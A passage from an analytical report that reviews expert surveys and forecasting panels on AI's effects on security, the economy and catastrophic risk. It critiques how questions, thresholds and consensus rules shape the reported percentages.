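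The CFR survey covers the economy in much more detail than the Institute for Security and Technology's. A little over half of respondents expected the productivity gains from AI to go mainly to the most developed economies. The 68 percent figure in Brandt and Segal's shorter article also includes those who expected a small number of private actors to take the gains, regardless of geography. The distinction matters to security planners because gains spread across the American economy enlarge the tax base that pays for ships and satellites, while gains held by a few companies help the state only if it can tax those companies or buy from them on reasonable terms.

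These answers also show that many respondents expect the ability to build AI to spread more widely than the wealth from it. If the people who answered the economic question had the same mix of views on capability as the whole sample, at least 22 percent of them expect both that dozens of actors will build frontier AI and that the economic gains will be concentrated.

According to Brandt and Segal, respondents thought white-collar work, including information technology and back-office services, would suffer most. They were more hopeful about scientific discovery and health care. This evidence is weaker than the other economic results because it comes from an optional, open-ended question, and the write-up gives no percentages.

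The wording matters even more for the Global South. The shorter article reports that 64 percent say meaningful benefits there would require a fundamental shift in how developers build AI, towards systems that need less data, energy and computing power. None of the answer options mentioned such a shift. The closest was that AI becomes "accessible at low cost, enabling leapfrogging". Respondents had to assume that new paths to development do appear, and then pick the most likely mechanism. AI could become cheap for users in Kenya because American or Chinese companies cut their prices, even if the models stayed just as large.

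Respondents thought that putting AI into military systems makes great-power conflict more likely by 2035, though Brandt and Segal don't give a percentage in their text. They link the result to the loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. But respondents ranked dangers like these in a separate question about the greatest source of escalation risk, so the survey doesn't establish that these dangers are why respondents expect more conflict. The result is consistent with the Institute for Security and Technology's finding on US–China escalation, though both samples are mostly American.

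Three-quarters of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent thought AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most. The shorter article describes the second result as a belief that labs will be the most powerful non-state actors. That is a different claim, because a militia that starts with little could gain more than a company and still be weaker. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. One of respondents' main worries was regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the agencies meant to oversee them.

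The survey barely covers the information domain. It mentions disinformation only in one answer option, about democratic backsliding, and lists the misreading of AI-generated signals among the escalation risks. The results therefore don't show whether these experts consider information more or less important than force or wealth.

### The Atlantic Council's survey of strategists

The Atlantic Council's survey comes closer to comparing domains, although AI is only a small part of it. The Council polled geostrategists and foresight practitioners in its own network from 14 November to 5 December 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 447 respondents were citizens of 72 countries. The Council's breakdown includes 231 US citizens, one Chinese citizen and no Russians, so the forecasts of Chinese power come almost entirely from citizens of other countries.

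Respondents predicted which power would lead the world in each of several areas in 2036. In the two previous editions, *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) and *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025), respondents predicted in which areas the United States would be dominant.

| Area | US dominant (asked 2023) | US dominant (asked 2024) | US leading (asked 2025) | China leading (asked 2025) |
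|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 81 percent | 71 percent | Nearly 75 percent | About a quarter at most |
| Technology | 63 percent | 58 percent | 47 percent | 44 percent |
| Economy | 52 percent | 49 percent | 33 percent | 58 percent |
| Diplomacy | 32 percent | 24 percent | 38 percent | 33 percent |

The questions behind the first two columns have the same wording, and confidence in American dominance fell in all four areas between them. Part of that fall may come from a change in who answered, because the share of respondents who were US citizens dropped from 60 percent to just under 55 percent.

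The change from 2024 to 2025 is harder to interpret because the wording changed. A country can lead without dominating, so the new wording should raise the American share. That probably explains most of the 14-point rise for diplomacy. The American share for economic power fell from 49 to 33 percent despite the new wording, which looks more like a real change of opinion. Even so, some respondents who would once have called the US economy dominant may have reconsidered when they had to compare it directly with China's.

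The economic forecast may also be wrong. In the Atlantic Council's full report, two of the council's own economics specialists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, argue that it very likely is. The American economy was $10 trillion larger than China's in 2024, and at 2025 growth rates China would not overtake it until 2041. Lipsky and Yin say that before the pandemic China was widely expected to become the largest economy, and that economists have since pushed back their dates. Respondents may have missed this change, or they may have been thinking of something other than total output, such as manufacturing or trade. Any poll of generalists carries this risk, because experts on strategy aren't necessarily good at forecasting growth.

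Answers also varied by region. Among respondents from the Global South, 76 percent expected China to be the top economic power, compared with 54 percent of the rest. Sixty percent of the Global South respondents expected the United States to lead militarily, compared with 76 percent of the others. The Global South group had about 80 people, more than half of them from Latin America and the Caribbean, so its answers are weak evidence of what experts in India or Africa think.

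None of these questions isolates the effect of AI. A respondent who expects China to lead economically could be thinking of AI, tariffs or the size of its workforce. The near tie on technology, 47 percent to 44, is the most relevant result for AI, but that question covers all innovation.

The survey's questions about AI were broad. Fifty-eight percent of respondents expected artificial general intelligence by 2036. The survey defined this as AI that at least matches human cognitive abilities on any task. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the council's technology programmes, was more doubtful and said that training ever larger models might not be enough to achieve it.

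Fifty-six percent of respondents thought AI would have a positive effect on global affairs over the decade, and 32 percent a negative one. Aylward and colleagues emphasise that the negative share had risen by three points in a year, but that is only about 13 people in a sample of this size, and the share had been higher in 2023, at 38 percent. In 2023, 56 percent of respondents over 50 expected a positive effect, compared with 39 percent of younger ones. About three-quarters of the 2025 sample were over 50, so a younger panel might well have been less positive.

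Fourteen percent of respondents said the biggest threat to global prosperity was job losses and economic disruption from technologies such as AI, up from 6 percent a year earlier. Thirty percent said it was war between major powers. Respondents could name only one threat, so someone who was very worried about jobs but slightly more worried about war counts only towards the 30 percent.

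## The Delphi study that compared sectors of society

Saeri and colleagues compared national security, information and finance on one scale, which the surveys of officials and foreign-policy experts did not do. Their Delphi panel rated how vulnerable these and 11 other sectors of society are to each of 24 risks from AI, and estimated how likely each risk is to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

The core team works at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the authors say it did not influence the data or the analysis. Two of its employees are among the paper's many authors. The bank's involvement is relevant because finance was among the most vulnerable sectors in the results, though a bank could hardly have influenced the answers of more than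 200 experts.

### How the panel rated the risks

The 24 risks come from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. To join the panel, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Members picked the risks they knew about and rated only those.

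The number of raters therefore ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. On average, each member claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, so an "expert" on a given risk is probably often someone who works on a related topic.

It also means that a different group rated each risk. If people who study dangerous AI capabilities are more worried in general than people who study toxic content, part of the gap between the ratings for those two risks comes from who rated them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas.

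To rate severity, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it a 20 percent chance. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Experts rated each sector on a five-point scale from "not at all vulnerable" to "extremely vulnerable". Vulnerability combined how much a sector depends on or interacts with AI and how badly it would be harmed if something went wrong, so banking and the military could get the same score for different reasons.

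Between rounds, participants saw the comments and AI-generated summaries of them. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Some participants changed their minds. One moved education from minimally to highly vulnerable to the risks of interacting AI agents, agreeing with other experts and pointing out that schools now use AI for tutoring and grading. Another participant read the objections and still rated every kind of organisation at least highly vulnerable to false information.

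The consensus rule requires 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to be exactly on it. A supplement gives the second figure as more than 50 percent, which could change whether borderline cases count as consensus.

The rule also works differently at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, at least half the ratings must be 5, so the second condition is met or nearly met. A median of 3 does not guarantee this, because if 40 percent of experts choose 2, 20 percent choose 3 and 40 percent choose 4, the median is 3 even though only 20 percent chose it.

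Saeri and colleagues report that experts agreed most at the extremes. When the panel rated groups of people and organisations, such as AI users and developers, 81 percent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, against 14 percent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The consensus rule may explain part of that gap. But its first condition would tend to narrow the gap, since a median of 5 leaves room only for 4s and 5s, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

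### The most vulnerable sectors

The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The definitions in the table come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public results page.

| Sector | What it covers | Risks behind the high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications, data processing | Disinformation and influence, loss of privacy |
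| National security | The armed forces | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Finance and insurance | Banks, insurers, investment firms, payment processors | Fraud and scams, security flaws in AI systems, AI system failures |

Experts reached consensus on the risks listed for information and national security, with median ratings of 4 or 5. The paper calls this "extreme vulnerability", although a 4 on the scale means only "highly vulnerable". Finance seems to differ little from these two sectors. It is second in the abstract's list, but the results section lists information and national security first and describes finance as similarly high.

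The sectors' exact order would mean little anyway, because the ranking uses a weighted average across the risks and so depends on how the catalogue divides them. The catalogue lists false information, loss of a shared reality, disinformation and toxic content as four separate risks, all of which affect publishers and broadcasters, but it groups malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons in a single entry. If it had split weapons into four risks and merged the information risks into one, national security could well have ranked clearly first. The risks behind each rating are more useful to a planner than the ranking.

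Vulnerability ratings differ across the economy. Experts put finance among the most vulnerable sectors, but they put the sector that combines agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing near the bottom, with typical medians of 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the limited use of AI in these industries, but note that the industries are still exposed to job losses. The information sector is also an industry, so it is narrower than the information domain in other polls.

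Experts strongly agreed that information and national security are highly vulnerable, and that accommodation and food services are not. They agreed less about the sectors in between, where the authors think experts were unsure how AI adoption will affect these industries.

Even the strong agreement about hotels and restaurants should be read with some care, because most raters were probably thinking of hotels, and the sector also includes civic, social and religious organisations. One panellist objected that attacks on these organisations can do unusual harm, citing the 2022 breach at the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

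These experts qualified through their knowledge of AI risks, so they may not know much about armies or banks. MIT lists practitioners from financial services among them, but only 12 of the 227 who gave a type of employer worked for a government. The national security rating therefore comes mostly from people outside government.

### The five most severe risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, where 3 means substantial harm and 4 means severe.

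| Risk | Experts | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95 percent interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5 percent (16.9–26.4) | 12 percent |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6 percent (12.0–21.6) | 7 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0 percent (15.1–27.5) | 12 percent |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0 percent (12.1–24.8) | 11 percent |
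| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8 percent (8.9–18.1) | 10 percent or less |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems' abilities, whether through misuse, accident or AI goals that conflict with ours.

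The five have almost identical average severities, so their order is not meaningful, but their chances of catastrophe differ more. False information has nearly the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks but a much lower chance of catastrophe, because experts expected more of its harm to fall in the middle of the scale. A government preparing for the worst case would rank these risks differently from one trying to reduce expected harm.

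The researchers got the intervals by recalculating each average many times on random redraws of the same answers. The intervals show how much the result depends on which panel members answered. They don't correct for the panel being more worried than other experts, which is likely because people could volunteer for it.

Saeri and colleagues applied the consensus rule only to vulnerability and responsibility. For severity, they reported averages, and they found that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. A mean of 21 percent could come from a group in which many people said 5 percent and some said 60.

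Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The panel never estimated the combined chance of at least one catastrophe, and the authors warn against calculating it as if the risks were independent. For 18 independent risks at 10 percent each, it would be 85 percent, but these risks overlap heavily. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between developers could be the reason the model was available.

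Five risks stayed above 10 percent with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralisation (11 percent). The last two are economic. Experts argued in their comments that the companies building AI are also best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes would not change this. Saeri and colleagues conclude that such problems call for measures like competition policy and labour protections.

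That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers add little support for it. The estimate for misalignment, the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, fell to 9 percent, and the difference between 9 and 11 percent is too small to justify different plans. The study describes 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks and notes that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it. It also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a strict licensing system.

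### A million deaths or $100 billion

The economic risks are also on the list partly because of how the study defines a catastrophe. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. According to the instructions MIT FutureTech published with the results, experts who thought several kinds of harm were possible were supposed to choose the highest severity level among them. A loss of more than $100 billion therefore counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

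The thresholds for deaths and economic losses in effect value a life at $100,000. One panellist described a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, who are out of work for a year. Their $100 billion in lost wages would count as catastrophic, the panellist wrote, even if society as a whole were flourishing. An attack that killed half a million people would count only as "severe" if judged on deaths alone.

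The Forecasting Research Institute paired deaths and damage differently. In the ninth wave of its survey, it asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That is the same dollar figure as in the Delphi study, but 20,000 times fewer deaths.

The scale's wording is also confusing because it describes a loss of $100 billion as "economic collapse", though that is only about a third of one percent of what the American economy produces in a year. An expert who went by the words would give a much lower probability than one who went by the number. Having 200,000 engineers out of work for five years would be enough to reach $100 billion, so an average of 11 percent for inequality and unemployment suggests that most experts had something worse in mind. The low dollar threshold must raise the estimate somewhat, but the published averages don't show by how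 much.

Some comments went further and treated the threshold as $20 billion a year for five years. According to these comments, losses from scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceed that threshold. The comments are anonymous and may all come from one person, which would limit their effect on the average. If the other experts on weapons and cyberattacks averaged 13 percent, one person who put all 100 points on catastrophe would raise the average by about one point. Eight such people would raise it to about 21 percent, the figure in the paper.

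The researchers had already raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss after a pilot with six experts. It had been $10 billion, but existing estimates put the damage from some risks above that. "Severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, so losses between the two thresholds had no category, and one panellist asked which level to choose for them. The researchers also admit that the different kinds of harm within a level may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to one million.

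Another difficulty is deciding what counts as harm from AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, a commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. A panellist similarly asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. The choice could greatly change the answer for fraud and cyberattacks, which were costly long before current AI.

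News coverage lost some of these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave both thresholds but described a catastrophe as "an event", although the question was about harm over five years, which can build up through many small losses. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) left the dollar threshold out of its summary. According to its headline, one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The study's figure of about one in five was the average probability of a catastrophe from such capabilities, not the share of experts who expect AI to develop them.

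Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The two guidelines they cite come from American agencies that manage dams. The main concern with dams is people dying in a flood, and it is less clear that the same standard should apply to lost wages.

The study acknowledges that its probabilities come from specialists without a record of accurate forecasts. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters do. The study also cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but with a threshold of 800 million deaths. Much of the gap between those estimates and the panel's must come from the threshold, and the rest could come from differences between the forecasters.

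### What the experts worried about most

The study also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. This time everyone saw the full list, whatever their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8 percent of the experts picked it. Power centralisation followed at 23.5 percent, disinformation and influence at 22.1 percent, and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality at 21.6 percent each. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so the top risk received only about twice the share expected by chance.

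The order of the top concerns also differs from the severity ranking. Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. False information ranked fifth by severity but was not among the five most common concerns, though two related risks were. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more vivid, or may care about things that the severity scale does not measure.

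The way the list divides the risks also affects their ranking. An expert worried about information in general had several entries to choose from, while everyone worried about weapons or hacking could pick the same one. The share who chose disinformation, loss of a shared reality or both is between 22.1 percent, if everyone who chose the less popular of the two also chose the other, and 43.7 percent, if nobody chose both. If that share is above 26.8 percent, a poll that merged the two risks would have ranked information ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

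## Forecasting panels whose answers can be checked

The Delphi study's probabilities came from specialists without a record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly to build such a record. Panellists answer a new set of defined questions roughly every month.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The organisers looked for prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who qualified through their forecasting record. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2 percent in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament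 run by an American intelligence research agency.

When the answer is a quantity, panellists usually give a low, a middle and a high estimate. The median expert's middle estimate was that people would use generative AI in 18 percent of American working hours in 2030. The low estimate, set at the 25th percentile, was 9 percent, so this expert sees a 75 percent chance that the share will be at least that high. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

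### How a question gets settled

The eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

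Nobody can test a system on every office job in the economy, so AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. Forecasters are therefore predicting their colleagues' opinion as well as the technology. The institute blurred the two in its first LEAP report and later corrected this.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave all of these median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (half of 80), and the chance would reach 50 percent sometime between 2050 and 2065.

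Many other questions are easier to settle because they depend on a figure that an outside body publishes, such as the FBI's annual total for cybercrime losses.

### Major harms

In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both said that if such an event happens, it has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035.

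Those dates are conditional too. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035 for experts and 35 percent for superforecasters, and about half that by 2031. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For a planner with a five-year budget, the chance of about one in six by 2031 is still more useful than the headline figure of 62 percent.

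Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower. The two groups may disagree less than their rankings suggest, though the order looks very different from the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, where adversarial misuse was easily the top threat. Many of the cyberattacks would count as misuse under that survey's broad category, and the threshold of 50 deaths is low enough for an accident to reach.

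The panel also forecast the risk of a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered separately for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The column without a scenario comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

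| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08 percent | 0.3 percent | 1 percent |
| By 2050 | 1 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| By 2100 | 2 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than 12 times the slow one. Better technology may not account for the whole gap, because forecasters could also have had in mind the more intense competition between states or weaker regulation that a world with rapid progress might have.

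In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after a disaster that killed less than a tenth of humanity. Some expected it to frighten governments into imposing protections before anything deadlier could happen.

### Cybercrime, repression and war

The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion in 2022. For 2031, the median expert predicts $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, experts see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many expect deception to drive the losses, through deepfakes and messages tailored to individual victims.

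These forecasts imply that losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. If losses doubled every three years, as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid AI progress. Even a pessimistic case of $70 billion would be below that trend. Experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, since three years is a short trend and reported losses also depend on how many victims contact the FBI.

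The ninth wave's question closest to the information domain was about authoritarianism. China and Russia are the only two of the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies as authoritarian. When given no scenario for AI progress, experts expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, they saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance and censorship. The forecast is about political systems, so it provides little evidence on whether foreign propaganda will work better.

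Experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

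These forecasts hardly cover war, except that military systems are a possible cause of the 50-death event. LEAP covered security and geopolitics in an earlier wave.

### Growth and jobs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports its own survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

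Economists saw a 47 percent chance that AI in 2030 will best match a "moderate" scenario, in which it can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and run semi-autonomous laboratories. They saw a 14 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario, in which it can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. But their median forecast for American economic growth to 2050 was only 2.5 percent a year. They explained that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Some also expected trade wars and an ageing population to offset part of the gain.

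In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for growth rises to 3.5 percent a year. The American economy would then produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. If the government spent 3 percent of output on defence, its defence budget that year would be about $330 billion larger, so the forecast also matters to military planners.

Rapid AI progress may not bring faster growth. Economists' 80 percent interval for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 percent, and its low end is below their forecast that assumed no particular scenario. Some economists thought that unrest, war or a mass exit from work could cancel the gains. The median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 is 55 percent under rapid progress, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. The economists attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest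 tenth of the population to own 80 percent of national wealth by 2050.

One proposal in the study was a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure. Economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030, the same as they expected from a retraining programme for workers whose jobs are at risk.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

In LEAP's first wave in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture is at level 9.

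The experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. The shift among experts and superforecasters was real but small. Fifteen percent of participants raised their answer by more than one level, 11 percent lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

Superforecasters were initially more cautious than experts, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress on at least one technical question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task takes a human expert and how reliably AI can do it. Superforecasters expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

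### Benchmarks that ran ahead of the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute had already scored an older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters forecast threats including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. It published its report on the tournament's near-term accuracy in September 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuaLITY (understanding long passages). Both groups erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

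LEAP's early results look similar. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines those comparisons with the institute's own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75 percent by 2030 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
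| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard coding problems | Median expert: 14 percent in 2026, 33 percent by the end of 2030 | 33 percent soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80 percent of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
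| Share of work that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None by October 2026 |

Todd is a LEAP panellist and chose which forecasts to compare, so this isn't a full scoring of the panel. Some of the misses are also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they look. A reader commented under the institute's post that the coding score was based on 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers. For the use of AI at work, LEAP had shown panellists a starting figure of 2 percent for 2024. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to around 4 percent, so a forecaster who correctly expected use to grow by half would still have given too low a number.

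The misses are also not independent, because a single surprise, that AI improved faster than before, would raise scores in mathematics and coding together, and probably revenue as well. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a steady number of points, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as one from 10 to 20. The results are good evidence that the panel underestimated how fast AI capabilities in general would improve, but they amount to fewer separate tests than the number of rows suggests.

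The last row matters most to a planner. Forecasters underestimated the technology, but they were right that it would not yet have changed the economy much. Delays in adoption limited its economic effect.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included a question on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts.

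In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. About a year earlier, the panel had given AI a 10 percent chance of solving such a problem within a period more than twice that long. Other groups' forecasts were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

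One such miss doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated, but it is evidence of which panellists forecast better. A quarter of experts had given at least 50 percent for 2030, and another quarter 10 percent or less. If one expert gave exactly 50 percent and another exactly 10, the outcome is five times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, which is a reason to shift trust towards the first expert in that proportion.

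In their written reasons, forecasters with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem, although a different company solved it first. Those with low forecasts pointed to the slow rate of past solutions and argued that current AI could not produce deep new ideas. The past rate turned out to be a poor guide because earlier solutions had come from people rather than AI.

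Some sceptics gave low numbers for another reason, the time it takes to award the prize. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and the only award so far took more than seven. If only an award could settle the question, a proof published in September 2026 would not count before September 2028, and a low forecast for 2027 would score well. That score would mislead a planner who wanted to know when AI could do such mathematics.

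### From benchmarks to wars

Benchmark results should be easier to forecast than wars between great powers, because benchmarks have clear scores, frequent results and a long upward trend to extrapolate, while such wars are rare and a handful of leaders can start or avoid one. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who forecast AI well have a much better record on technology than on politics. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions that got chatbots and AI agents mostly right and political and cultural change mostly wrong. One scenario is weak evidence, but the general point is plausible.

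Unlike the experts, LEAP's superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, but Todd found that they and the public underestimated AI most. Forecasting how AI will change war requires skill in predicting both AI and geopolitics, so neither the experts nor the superforecasters have a record on the whole question.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied forecasts on slow-moving matters such as national borders. (Philip Tetlock is also the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist.) Accuracy fell with time, and it fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage even over shorter periods. The researchers also considered how a single different event would have changed the scores. An Iranian nuclear weapon before 2022 would have increased the experts' advantage, and a nuclear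 war would have eliminated it.

Scoring is almost useless for the rarest outcomes. Suppose one panellist gives a 0.3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 5 percent. If a catastrophe happens, the scores will no longer matter. If none happens, the first panellist will have assigned 99.7 percent to what occurred and the second 95 percent. That favours the first by a factor of only 1.05, compared with five for the Millennium Prize question.

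The underestimates of AI progress are more relevant to some of these other forecasts than to others. An army has to buy a new system, connect it to old equipment and train people to use it, and practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained about those steps. A fraudster or propagandist can use a new model on the day it comes out. Forecasts that assume slow AI progress are therefore probably more misleading about cybercrime and influence operations than about armed forces.

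A reader who thinks the panel still expects AI to progress too slowly can also use the scenarios to adjust its forecasts. For example, they could raise the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 from the overall 2 percent towards the 5 percent that experts gave for rapid progress. This adjusts for the panel's view of how fast AI will progress but still relies on its view of the consequences, which nobody has yet been able to test. Only one scenario can come true, so the institute will never be able to score the forecasts for the other.

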